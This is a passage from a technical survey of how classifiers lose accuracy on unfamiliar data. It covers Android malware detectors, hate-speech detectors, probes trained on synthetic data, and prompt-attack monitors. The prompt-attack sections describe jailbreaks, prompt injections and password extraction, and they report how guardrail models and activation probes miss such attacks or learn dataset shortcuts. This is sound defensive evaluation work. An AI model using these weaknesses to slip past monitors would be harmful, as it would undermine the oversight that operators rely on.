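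All the Android figures above depend on antivirus verdicts. In *AndroTruth*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked such verdicts against security analysts' published reports on 8,172 malicious apps from 187 families. They ran two standard tools that derive a family name from antivirus results. For 25.4% of the apps that both tools named, the tools agreed with each other but contradicted the analysts. Classifiers trained on antivirus-derived names matched the analysts' names about 60% of the time, compared with more than 96% for classifiers trained on the analysts' names.

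These errors concern which family an app belongs to, not whether it is malicious, so they cast more doubt on the counts of vanishing and returning families than on the F1 scores.

Labels of malicious and harmless can also be wrong. Bai and colleagues found samples of a malware family called Gigabud that no antivirus program had flagged. TESSERACT and McNdroid would label such an app harmless, so a detector that caught it would be marked wrong. The newest malware is most likely to be mislabelled, because antivirus companies have had the least time to recognise it. That may be part of the reason malware seems almost to disappear from McNdroid in 2024 and 2025. Both studies also left out apps with one to three antivirus detections, which made up about 13% of the archive TESSERACT drew on. These apps are probably among the hardest to classify, and a deployed detector would have to classify them.

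The tests also can't separate ordinary change from evasion, because an app's date doesn't show why its author changed it. Google revises Android, developers adopt new libraries, criminals move to new schemes, and malware authors rewrite their code to get past antivirus programs. Kamol and colleagues found that call-graph features changed more among harmless apps than among malicious ones, so evasion can't be the only cause. Malware authors who did try to evade detection were probably targeting commercial antivirus products, not the detectors in these studies, which researchers trained later on archived apps. DREBIN's F1 could therefore fall from 0.91 to 0.58 without anyone trying to evade DREBIN.

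## Abuse and prompt-attack classifiers tested on data from other sources

Most hate-speech datasets contain only texts and labels, so researchers cannot sort the posts by date or author. But they can train a classifier on one dataset and test it on another that a different team collected and labelled for supposedly the same kind of content. Researchers who build detectors for attacks on chatbots have begun to do this too. An operator's own traffic is in effect another dataset that the classifier has never seen. Two datasets can differ in platform, topics, how the team found examples and how it instructed its annotators, so a drop in score has many possible causes.

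### Hate-speech detectors on one another's data

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) rebuilt several published hate-speech detectors in *All You Need is "Love"*, from a simple classifier that counts character sequences to neural networks. They scored each detector by macro-F1, the average of its F1 for hateful posts and its F1 for ordinary ones. They retrained four designs on each of four datasets, and the designs scored within 0.07 of one another on held-out posts from the same dataset. Testing a trained detector on a different dataset changed its score far more than switching designs did. In the table, the first row is a character-counting classifier and the others are neural networks of one design.

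| Trained on | Wikipedia attacks | Hateful tweets | Racist and sexist tweets | Tweets on refugees and Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia attacks | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Hateful tweets | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Racist and sexist tweets | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Tweets on refugees and Muslims | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

Many of the scores on data from other sources are no better than a program could get by giving every post the same label. On the Wikipedia comments, about 12% of which are attacks, flagging nothing gives a macro-F1 of 0.47 and flagging everything gives about 0.11. The three networks trained on tweets scored between 0.11 and 0.14 on these comments.

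### Leaked tweets, prolific authors and football

Some of the scores that researchers reported on their own data were also too high. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) re-examined two systems with F1 scores above 93% on a popular set of about 16,000 tweets that Waseem and Hovy had labelled as racist, sexist or neither. One system had learned its word features from all the labelled tweets, including the test tweets. When Arango and colleagues restricted this step to the training tweets, macro-F1 fell from 93.1% to 73.1%. The developers of the other system had tripled the hateful tweets before splitting the data. With a tenth of the data held out, about 99% of the hateful test tweets would then have a copy in the training set. When Arango and colleagues tripled them after the split instead, macro-F1 fell from 94.5% to 79.6%.

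Even a correct random split of these tweets is flawed, because two users wrote 65% of the hateful ones. Arango and colleagues calculate that a program could reach an F1 of 87% just by recognising those two users' tweets. When they split the data again so that no user appeared in both training and test sets, the two systems caught only 15.4% and 3.5% of the hateful tweets. This test is severe, since one person wrote more than 90% of the racist tweets and a classifier could learn little from them about how anyone else expresses racism. But an operator who trained a classifier on this dataset would be relying on the same narrow set of examples.

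The systems did about as badly on tweets from a 2019 competition on hate against immigrants and women, catching 12.5% and 13.2% of the hateful ones. Arango and colleagues then limited each user to 250 training tweets per class and added hateful tweets from another dataset. The F1 for hateful tweets rose from about 21% to 53% for one system and from about 22% to 62% for the other, which Arango and colleagues present as a substantial improvement. Much of the gain came from the systems flagging tweets more readily. They wrongly flagged 58% and 67% of the harmless tweets, up from 4% and 6.5%, and their overall accuracy fell. Since 42% of the competition tweets were hateful, a program that flagged every tweet would have had an F1 of 59%.

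The Waseem and Hovy dataset has a third flaw, which comes from how its makers found the tweets. Abuse makes up at most about 3% of random tweets, so researchers often search for words that tend to accompany it. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that the search used for this dataset had brought in many sexist remarks about women as football commentators. "Commentator" and "football" were among the three words most strongly associated with abuse in the dataset. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the dataset and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were. The held-out tweets had the same bias as the training tweets, so testing on them could not reveal the problem.

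Wiegand and colleagues also found a case where moving to another source did little harm. Two of their six datasets, one from Wikipedia and one from Twitter, are random samples with extra abuse added. A classifier trained on the Wikipedia comments had an F1 of 85.8% on the tweets, compared with 87.3% for one trained on the tweets themselves. In the other direction, the figures were 84.7% and 88.2%. The classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets scored 80.5% in cross-validation but only 53% to 62% on the other five datasets. They attribute the difference mainly to sampling. The kind of abuse may also matter. About three quarters of the abusive posts in the two near-random datasets contain an openly abusive word, compared with 44% in the Waseem and Hovy set, and insults such as "idiot" are easy to recognise on any platform.

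### Short cases that each test one ability

Testing a detector on a second dataset can show that it fails without showing what it gets wrong. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) therefore groups 3,728 short test cases into 29 tests, each of one ability. The researchers chose the abilities from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests contain different forms of hate, such as threats, slurs and altered spellings. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as "I love immigrants", which differs by one word from a hateful case. Five annotators judged every case. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers discarded the case and all others from the same template.

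They tested two versions of the language model BERT, which they had trained further on two Twitter datasets, and two commercial products, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw and SiftNinja from Two Hat. The table shows the percentage of cases that each labelled correctly.

| Cases | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful cases | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
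| All harmless cases | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Hate with spaces between letters | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |

The two BERT models had held-out macro-F1 scores of about 0.70, close to the best results of the time. On these cases, their accuracy was 63% and 60%, lower than the 69% they would have scored by flagging everything. The BERT models and Perspective seem to have relied heavily on keywords. SiftNinja's good results on harmless cases mean little because it flagged hardly anything.

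A good HateCheck score is weaker evidence than a bad one. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. Results from 2026 support this. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) ran current models on HateCheck and three other hate-speech datasets, giving each model the dataset's definition of hate. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had a macro-F1 of 0.98 on HateCheck, so the failures of 2020 have largely gone. On the other datasets it scored 0.90, 0.78 and 0.68. The HateCheck cases have also been public for six years, so recent models may have seen them in training. Classifiers that the researchers trained on a single dataset still lost up to 54 points of macro-F1 on another.

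Models that screen prompts for chatbots can lose as much. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares scores on public benchmarks with scores on newly written prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model on the public benchmarks, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. The paper suggests that some models may have been trained on the public test prompts. If Qwen3Guard-8B was one of them, its 91.0% was not a fair held-out score, and an operator who chose it for that score had no way to tell.

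### Leaving out one dataset of prompt attacks at a time

A probe can screen prompts with less compute. It is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate one set of harmful requests from one set of harmless ones. Held-out accuracy was always above 98%, but a probe on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B caught only 29% of the requests in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests not used in its training. With only two training datasets, a probe could have relied on any difference in style between them instead of on harmfulness. More varied training data might help.

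*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful information, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a chatbot's safeguards), attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email or other material that an AI agent reads. The harmless prompts range from Enron office emails to everyday questions for a chatbot. The main classifier is a logistic regression. For each prompt, it takes 4,096 activations from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message and adds them up with learned weights.

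Fomin evaluated it with a leave-one-dataset-out test. The classifier trains on all the datasets except one, labels the prompts in the missing one, and starts again with another dataset left out. Fomin merged two password datasets that shared the same instructions, which left 17 rounds. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation, 0.997 on official held-out test sets and 0.912 in the leave-one-dataset-out test. The share of malicious and harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order thus rose from 0.4% to about 9%. Three other language models gave similar results:

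| Language model | Cross-validation AUC | Leave-one-dataset-out AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Cross-validation ranked both Qwen probes slightly ahead of the Llama probe, but the Llama probe did much better on unfamiliar datasets.

Part of the fall in AUC may come from the calculation, because Fomin pooled the predictions from all the rounds. The AUC therefore compares scores from probes trained on different data. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, some pairs of prompts will be ranked in the wrong order even if each probe ranks its own prompts well. The accuracy figures for individual datasets avoid this problem, and most of them fell too. The table covers the six datasets with official test sets.

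| Dataset | Accuracy on held-out test set | Accuracy with dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (jailbreaks and injections) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron (office mail, all harmless) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset (injections) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard (manipulated context) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

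The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences, such as the one for deepset, may come from sampling. But the losses range from about 1 to 25 points, and the held-out scores don't predict which datasets will have the largest losses. Results also depend on the language model. When InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, was left out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks and the one on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

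Leaving out one dataset can also be too easy a test, because similar datasets may remain in training. Two of the datasets consist of direct harmful requests. When Fomin left both out of training at once, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%.

Fomin works for Zenity, a security company, and the paper also compares the probe with rival detectors. At a similar false-positive rate on harmless prompts, the probe caught 60% of jailbreaks and Meta's LlamaGuard caught 29%, although LlamaGuard caught 97% of direct harmful requests and the probe 65%. Readers may want to discount this comparison because of Fomin's employer. Commercial interest is less likely to explain the main finding, which counts against Fomin's own kind of classifier.

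### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so a classifier that recognises the layout of an Enron email can label it harmless without checking for an attack. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the activations and 96.6% using more detailed features derived from them.

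Based on the class counts, a program that identified each prompt's dataset and answered with that dataset's majority label would be right on about 90% of all prompts, even if it couldn't tell an attack from a harmless request within any dataset. Recognizing the dataset helps in cross-validation, because every dataset also appears in training, but it doesn't help in the leave-one-dataset-out test, where the Llama probe's average accuracy was 81.8%.

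That a shortcut is available does not prove that the probe uses it, so Fomin also tested individual features. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a list of 131,072 features. Only a few dozen are active at a time, and ideally each stands for one concept. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in a classifier trained on all the datasets and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight when dataset $i$ is left out, the feature's retention is

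$$r_j=\min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A retention near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. A value near 0 means its weight depends on one dataset. A negative value means the feature switches between being evidence for an attack and evidence against one. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was at most 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts by this rule on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 on Gemma-3-27B. Six of the 14 were active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so a simpler check would have passed them. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when jayavibhav was left out.

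The cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary, and the share of shortcuts on Llama ranges from 14% to 56% for cut-offs between 0.3 and 0.7. Weights are also an imperfect guide, because if two features usually occur together, a small change in the training data can move weight from one to the other, even when both reflect real attacks. When Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features, pooled AUC changed by only 0.1 points, since other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap between cross-validation and the leave-one-dataset-out test.

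### Seven repairs and a change of prompt

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including training the classifier so that a second network could not tell the datasets apart, giving small datasets more weight, balancing the classes, and deleting shortcut features. Their effects on the overall leave-one-dataset-out score ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7.

In the remedy with the largest loss, Fomin found the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the dataset and removed them before training. Detection of one set of email injections improved by 21.4 points, but detection of the InjecAgent attacks fell by 34.4 points. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, as one would expect when a dataset consists entirely of attacks of one type. Domain adaptation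 involves a similar trade-off, because making two sources look alike can destroy information that the classifier needs.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, had more success by adding a short instruction after the user's message that asked the language model to classify the input as malicious or benign. They applied the probe at the end of that instruction. In leave-one-dataset-out tests on 13 benchmarks, average AUC rose by 3.8 points on a Llama model, 3.2 on a Gemma model and 0.6 on a Qwen model whose scores were already high. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked nearly as well, so most of the gain came from asking for a classification at all. They do not claim that the added instruction closes the gap.

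### Wrong answers or different labels

A detector can score lower on a second dataset without making more mistakes under the definition of abuse it was trained on, because the two datasets may define abuse differently. In the study by Paschalides and colleagues, one dataset excludes attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual, while another includes hostility based on any innate characteristic. A classifier that had learned the first definition perfectly would let through attacks on men for being men, and each of those decisions would be an error under the second dataset's labels. Such conflicts contribute to $\lambda$, the term in the domain-adaptation bound that nobody can estimate without labels from the new source.

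Some of the results above involve this problem. Gröndahl and colleagues ran five detectors on tweets that annotators had labelled offensive but not hateful, and four of the detectors called most of them hateful. The labels used to train those four may not have separated the two categories. The fifth got 89% right, but only because over 40% of the words were missing from its vocabulary and it treated unknown words as a sign of ordinary speech. One commercial detector in Fomin's comparison caught none of the direct harmful requests. Its developers built it to detect prompt injections, which don't include plain requests for things like bomb-making instructions.

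The two effects can be separated if annotators relabel some of the new texts. Write $h$ for the classifier's answer, $y_A$ for the correct label under the definition used in training, and $y_B$ for the label in the second dataset. Then, on the second dataset's texts,

$$\Pr(h\neq y_B)\;\leq\;\Pr(h\neq y_A)+\Pr(y_A\neq y_B).$$

The first term on the right is the classifier's error under the original labeling instructions, and the second is the disagreement between the two sets of labels. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 5% on held-out posts and 25% on another dataset. Annotators then relabel a random sample of the new posts under the original instructions, and the error rate on that sample is 12%. Of the 20-point increase in error, 7 points are real deterioration and 13 come from the change of labels.

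*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) relabelled examples from nine safety datasets because translating the old categories into new ones "introduces mismatch and noise". The researchers accepted a label when three language models agreed on it, which settled 20,133 cases, and people judged the rest. This reduces the work of relabelling, but any mistake that all three models share becomes part of the new labels.

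Another method is to change the definition and keep the texts the same. When Paschalides and colleagues gave models a dataset's own definition, up to 28% of a model's answers changed. Yet agreement with the dataset's labels improved significantly in only 29% of the comparisons and worsened in as many. Evidently, the annotators did not follow the written definition closely. On a set of social media comments, GPT-6 Sol scored 0.68 and a small model called Decider scored 0.80. On the clear-cut HateCheck cases, GPT-6 Sol scored 0.98 and Decider only 0.73. Decider probably did better on the comments because what it classifies as hate speech happens to match what those annotators labeled as hate speech, not because it is better at recognizing hate speech in general.

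How strictly an operator applies a rule can matter as much as its wording. *FlexGuard* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard's score on prompts fell by 19.2% when the standard changed from strict to loose. Low disagreement between definitions can also just mean that the examples were easy. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), six definitions of hate speech and a set of human labels disagreed with one another on at most 20 in 1,000 HarmBench conversations. HarmBench has no category for hate speech, so most of its conversations were probably easy to call harmless under any definition.

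Differences in labeling cannot explain every drop. When Arango and colleagues kept users in the training data out of the test data, the labels and annotators stayed the same, but detection still fell sharply. Most tweets about football are not abuse under anyone's definition. Ordinary office mail is not a prompt attack either, yet the Llama probe wrongly flagged 17.4% of the Enron messages when they were missing from its training data, compared with 0.8% on the held-out test.

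Wang and colleagues built such undisputed cases by having a language model replace the harmful part of each request and keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless versions. When the same harmless content was reworded, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of it correctly. They had evidently learned the requests' sentence structure as well as, or instead of, their harmfulness. Real users rarely write requests like these, so the flagging rates don't estimate how often the probes would raise false alarms in use.

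The remedy for a drop in performance depends on its cause. More varied training data may help if the classifier has learned shortcuts, but if the datasets' definitions conflict, the operator needs new labels or a classifier whose definition is easy to change. Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) tried such a classifier in *xList-Hate*. A language model answers ten questions about each post, such as whether it targets a protected group, and a small decision tree trained on the dataset's labels turns the answers into a verdict. This method scored lower than ordinary training on the original dataset but held up better on others. Paschalides and colleagues also split the decision into questions, but combined the answers using fixed rules they wrote from each definition. Their method improved results significantly in 20% of comparisons and made them worse in about 37%.

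## How classifiers trained on synthetic data fare on real data

Most of the classifiers discussed so far learned from examples that people had collected, but for some tasks engineers can't collect enough. Requests for help with a biological weapon are rare and dangerous to circulate, users' conversations are private, and a new kind of attack has no past examples. Engineers therefore ask a generative model to write the examples, called synthetic data. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, says this is the standard way to train probes that monitor language models, because labelled conversations are scarce for the behaviour that operators most want to catch.

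### What a synthetic held-out split leaves out

The generator usually supplies the labels too. An engineer asks it for 300 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones, and labels each text by which instruction produced it. A random split then puts texts from the same generator, labeled by the same standard of harm, into both the training set and the test set. If the generator puts every question about bleach among the harmful requests, the classifier will learn this mistake and score higher on the test because of it. A held-out accuracy of 99% therefore shows only that the classifier reproduces the generator's labels on the kind of text the generator writes.

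A classifier can also use the generator's stylistic habits as shortcuts. For *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to generate conversations with high and low stakes. At first the texts relied too heavily on particular words to convey the stakes. The researchers changed their procedure and filtered out samples dominated by such words, but some of the problem remained, and mild phrasing such as "minor wound" could still mislead their probe about a serious situation.

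Synthetic data tend to omit rare cases altogether. Language models often pick each word from only the likelier candidates, and any finite sample misses some rare kinds of text. Wang, Qi and colleagues (*Data Value in the Age of Scaling*, 2025) model this by ranking kinds of content from most to least common. Kind $i$ has a probability proportional to $i^{-\beta}$ in real data, and the synthetic data stop at rank $k$. With $\beta=1.5$ and $k=100$, the missing kinds make up about 7.6% of the real data. A classifier could be wrong about all of them without lowering its accuracy on a synthetic test.

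In the same model, mixing in real data helps only slowly. Progress stalls once the common kinds are familiar, at roughly $k^\beta$ training examples, and resumes at roughly $k^\beta/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the fraction of the data that is real. In this example, if a tenth of the data is real, the stall lasts from about 1,000 examples to about 10,000, apart from constant factors.

### Covered and uncovered inputs

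Odunlami and colleagues ask when training on synthetic data provably works. They assume that a given input has the same label probabilities in synthetic and real data, so their theorems concern only which inputs the generator produces, not its labelling mistakes.

Suppose that the generator can produce every real input, and that no input is more than $M$ times as common in real data as in synthetic data. The bound on the classifier's error on real data then shrinks at the same rate with more synthetic examples as it would with more real ones, although the bound in the proof is weaker by a factor of $\sqrt M$, or about 4.5 for $M=20$. If the ratio of real to synthetic frequency has no upper limit but its average square is finite, the bound can shrink much more slowly. Leaving aside any error that the classifier's design makes unavoidable, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data in the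 first case and 256 times as much in the second.

Odunlami and colleagues illustrated the favourable case with synthetic points spread over a disc and real points confined to a ring inside it. Over 100 training runs, networks trained on the disc improved about as fast as networks trained on the ring. With small training sets, the disc-trained networks' results varied much more, because sometimes few of the disc's points fell on the ring. The researchers therefore advise generating many more synthetic examples than the number of real ones one would collect.

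More synthetic examples don't help with real inputs that the generator never produces. Consider a classifier that gives the best answer on every input the generator can produce and the worst answer on all others. It matches the best possible classifier on synthetic data, so no score computed from that data can distinguish the two, even with unlimited examples. If every input has one clearly correct label, this classifier's error rate on real data is 10% when the generator misses 10% of real inputs, and 100% when it misses all of them. Odunlami and colleagues prove that any family of classifiers flexible enough to imitate this one contains a member that does almost as badly.

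A generator's output can look right and still include none of the real inputs. In the earlier example of odd- and even-numbered points on a line, every old point had new ones beside it, but the two sets shared no points. The same could be true of photographs and generated pictures if every generated picture carried a faint trace of its origin. The distance between the two distributions, measured by how far probability would have to move to turn one into the other, could then be tiny, and a classifier trained on the generated pictures could still fail on every photograph.

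How badly ordinary training does on real data depends on which inputs the synthetic data lacks. Odunlami and colleagues started with identical real and synthetic discs, then gradually moved the synthetic one across the boundary between the two classes. One class disappeared from the training data, and the error on real points rose abruptly to the level of random guessing. At a shift near that rise, the best training runs still had the lowest achievable error, while the worst did no better than guessing. When the researchers moved the disc along the boundary instead, both classes stayed in the training data, and the typical network did much better than guessing even after the discs no longer overlapped.

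### A bound for smooth classifiers

The worst-case classifier has to switch its answer abruptly between a synthetic input and a real one right beside it. A limit on how fast the classifier can change rules this out. Let $f(x)$ be its score, positive for one class and negative for the other, and let $f^*(x)$ be the true log-odds of the two classes, which is positive when the first class is more likely. Suppose that $f$ changes by at most $L_f$ per unit of distance and $f^*$ by at most $L^*$. Around each synthetic input $x$ that the classifier labels correctly, draw a ball of radius

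$$r(x)=\min\left(\frac{|f(x)|}{L_f},\ \frac{|f^*(x)|}{L^*}\right).$$

Neither function can reach zero inside the ball, so both the classifier's answer and the correct answer stay the same there. The classifier is therefore right about every real input inside any of the balls. Its error on real data exceeds the lowest achievable error by at most the share of real inputs outside all the balls.

For example, if $f(x)=3$, $L_f=2$, $f^*(x)=4$ and $L^*=4$, the radius is 1, the smaller of $3/2$ and $4/4$. If 8% of real inputs lie outside every ball, the classifier's accuracy falls by at most eight percentage points.

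The first part of the radius works like the certificates for Lipschitz networks described earlier. The second part limits how quickly the correct label can change, which depends on the world and not on the classifier. This limit may be of little use for written messages, because changing one word can reverse the correct label, as in the earlier pair of messages about passwords. The balls would then have to be very small. Engineers can choose a smaller $L_f$, but a classifier that changes too slowly may fit the true labels badly. They can't choose $L^*$, and without labelled real inputs they can't check a guess about it in the regions that the generator missed.

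### Big cats, bears and ninety networks

Odunlami and colleagues then used 10,400 ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. A vision-language model described each photograph, and three image generators made new pictures from all the descriptions. A fourth generator used only some of them. A classifier trained to tell the photographs from the generated pictures did so almost perfectly, although many of the generated pictures look real to people. Two distributions have no overlap exactly when some classifier can separate them without error. The result suggests that the generators cover little of the real distribution, so the favourable theorem probably does not apply.

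Odunlami and colleagues deliberately built the worst case by training a network on correctly labelled synthetic pictures and on photographs with inverted labels. Its error was 0.5% on synthetic pictures and 99.25% on photographs, so it would have looked excellent in a held-out test on synthetic pictures. But it got photographs wrong because it had learned from mislabelled ones, and the researchers expect that a normal training run would almost certainly never produce such a network.

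To see what normal training does, Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 networks from 14 design families on synthetic images alone. Networks with lower error on held-out synthetic images tended to have lower error on photographs. The relation was roughly linear for each of the four generators, with an $r^2$ of 0.92 for the best, Qwen-Image. Because the synthetic images and photographs seem to overlap very little, the researchers attribute the result to tendencies built into neural networks and their training, but nobody has explained why these tendencies work so well here.

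As with accuracy on the line, the correlation helps an engineer choose between networks but doesn't show how often the chosen one will be wrong. The synthetic pictures were also unusually well matched to the photographs, because each was generated from a description of a particular photograph. Engineers who use synthetic data because they have no real examples can't match their data this way.

### Probes that learned from GPT-4o

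Researchers have found a similar mix of good ranking and uncertain accuracy in text classifiers. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a model's answer could lead to significant harm. GPT-4o generated all the training text. They tested the probes on six outside datasets, five of them written by people, including chatbot conversations, medical notes and posts about mental health. The probes' average AUC was above 0.91, about the same as that of medium-sized language models that use vastly more computation.

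At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55%. The high AUC does not show this because AUC is not calculated at a single threshold. Suppose one conversation in a hundred is high-stakes. Among 10,000 conversations, the probe would then catch 43 of the 100 high-stakes ones and wrongly flag 99 others. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that such a probe is not enough on its own where a false alarm affects users. They recommend using it as a first filter, since it takes little compute, and sending the conversations it flags to a stronger model.

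Even the 43% comes from a favourable test. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations and also labelled the test ones, so the test would not penalise a probe for learning GPT-4o's particular idea of high stakes. This may not have inflated the scores much, because people who labelled some of the conversations by hand largely agreed with GPT-4o, sometimes more than they agreed with one another. Two other choices are more likely to have helped the probe. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded those with middling ratings or low confidence. They also balanced the classes.

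A deployed probe also receives the ambiguous conversations that were filtered out of the test. Suppose these make up a fifth of the harmless traffic and the probe flags 10% of them, compared with 1% of the clear cases. The overall false-positive rate is then 2.8%, almost three times the 1% that the filtered test would show.

Small amounts of real data helped a lot. Adding 32 labelled conversations from the same source as the test data already improved the probes, and with more, they outperformed the best language model in the comparison. Probes trained on both synthetic and real conversations still did better than probes trained on the real ones alone, even with 256 real conversations, although the advantage shrank as that number grew.

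### How much synthetic text is enough

Checkervarty measured how probes improve with more synthetic training text. Four language models wrote conversations for three tasks: detecting high-stakes situations, detecting replies that could harm a person, and detecting whether a reply follows the user's instructions. The probes read the activations of Google's Gemma-3-27B, and the tests covered 14 outside datasets. The generators received either only the concept or the concept and a description of the kinds of conversation in the test data. The table gives the range of average AUC across the four generators for probes trained on 590 synthetic examples. The last column gives results for probes trained and tested on separate parts of the outside datasets.

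| Task | Generator knows only the concept | Generator also has a description | Trained on the outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.84–0.90 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.98 |
| Harmful replies | 0.87–0.89 | 0.86–0.91 | at least 0.98 |
| Following instructions | 0.67–0.79 | 0.71–0.93 | 0.98 |

With a description, about 80 examples were enough to bring the high-stakes and harm probes close to their final level. The instruction probes needed several hundred, and some were still improving at 590. Without a description, extra data could make probes worse. One generator's instruction probes fell from an AUC of 0.78 with 80 examples to 0.71 with 590.

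The tasks differ mainly in how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation works on other kinds. When trained and tested on the same kind, probes learned about equally fast on all three tasks. But a high-stakes probe trained on one kind of synthetic conversation had an AUC of 0.98 on the other kinds, while an instruction probe had only 0.80. A reply can fail to follow instructions by refusing a harmless request or by contradicting a document, and training on examples of the first does little to help a probe detect the second.

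More synthetic data did not close the remaining gap. When Checkervarty trained probes on generated conversations of the same kind as the test data, the AUC levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96, whereas with real conversations of that kind it rose to between 0.99 and 1.00. A score on held-out synthetic data alone would not reveal this ceiling, because any errors the generator makes about that kind of conversation would also appear in the test set.

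Checkervarty also used separate real conversations from the same sources to decide when to stop training these probes, and wrote the descriptions knowing how the test sets were built. An operator who knows less about future traffic should expect results closer to the first column.

A classifier trained on synthetic text can be more accurate than the model that wrote the text. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) had a large Llama model write examples in 11 languages for tasks such as sorting sentences by topic or recognising what a user wants. Smaller models trained on as few as 50 of these examples often classified more accurately than the large model. With all the examples, their average advantage was about ten percentage points, and it was largest in languages with little text online. This may be because writing a sentence about a given topic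 is easier for a model than identifying the topic of a given sentence.

The generator in this experiment had ten human-labelled examples in its prompt, and it checked the quality of its own output. The benefit also varied by task. In classifying English and German texts as positive or negative, fine-tuned small models stayed about 5% behind the generator. Pecher and colleagues found that synthetic examples could match human-labelled ones when there were very few of either, but their benefit soon levelled off as the numbers grew. They attribute this to generated text being less varied.

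### Malware records and Wi-Fi traffic

Synthetic malware data gave much worse results in *LLM-Generated Samples for Android Malware Detection* (Rollinson and Polatidis, 2025). The researchers trained a small OpenAI model on records of known malicious apps and had it generate new records. Each record lists features such as an app's permissions and how often it calls system functions, so the model produced rows of numbers, not working malware. They trained five kinds of classifier on the synthetic records and records of real harmless apps, then tested them on real apps, half of them malicious. The ranges cover the five classifiers.

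| Malware family | Accuracy, trained on real malware | Accuracy, trained on synthetic malware | Real malware caught after synthetic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankBot | 99–100% | 58–74% | 18–48% |
| Locker | 97–99% | 50–57% | 1–18% |
| Airpush | about 98% | 80–89% | 61–79% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the Locker classifiers had learned almost nothing useful. This may be because all the malicious records in the training set were synthetic and all the harmless ones were real, so a classifier could separate them by recognising the generator's style. It would then label real malware harmless, because real malware lacks that style. This would explain why the classifiers missed so much malware but wrongly flagged at most 5% of the harmless apps. Classifiers that relied on the generator's style would also get an excellent score on a held-out part of their training data.

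A random forest trained on synthetic BankBot records ranked real apps well, with an AUC of 0.98, but caught only 39% of the malware, with no false alarms. As with the ageing Android detectors, a lower threshold would have caught more, and an operator could have used labelled real examples to choose it. Adjusting the threshold would not have fixed the neural network trained on Locker records, which had an AUC of 0.35 and so usually ranked real malware as less suspicious than harmless apps.

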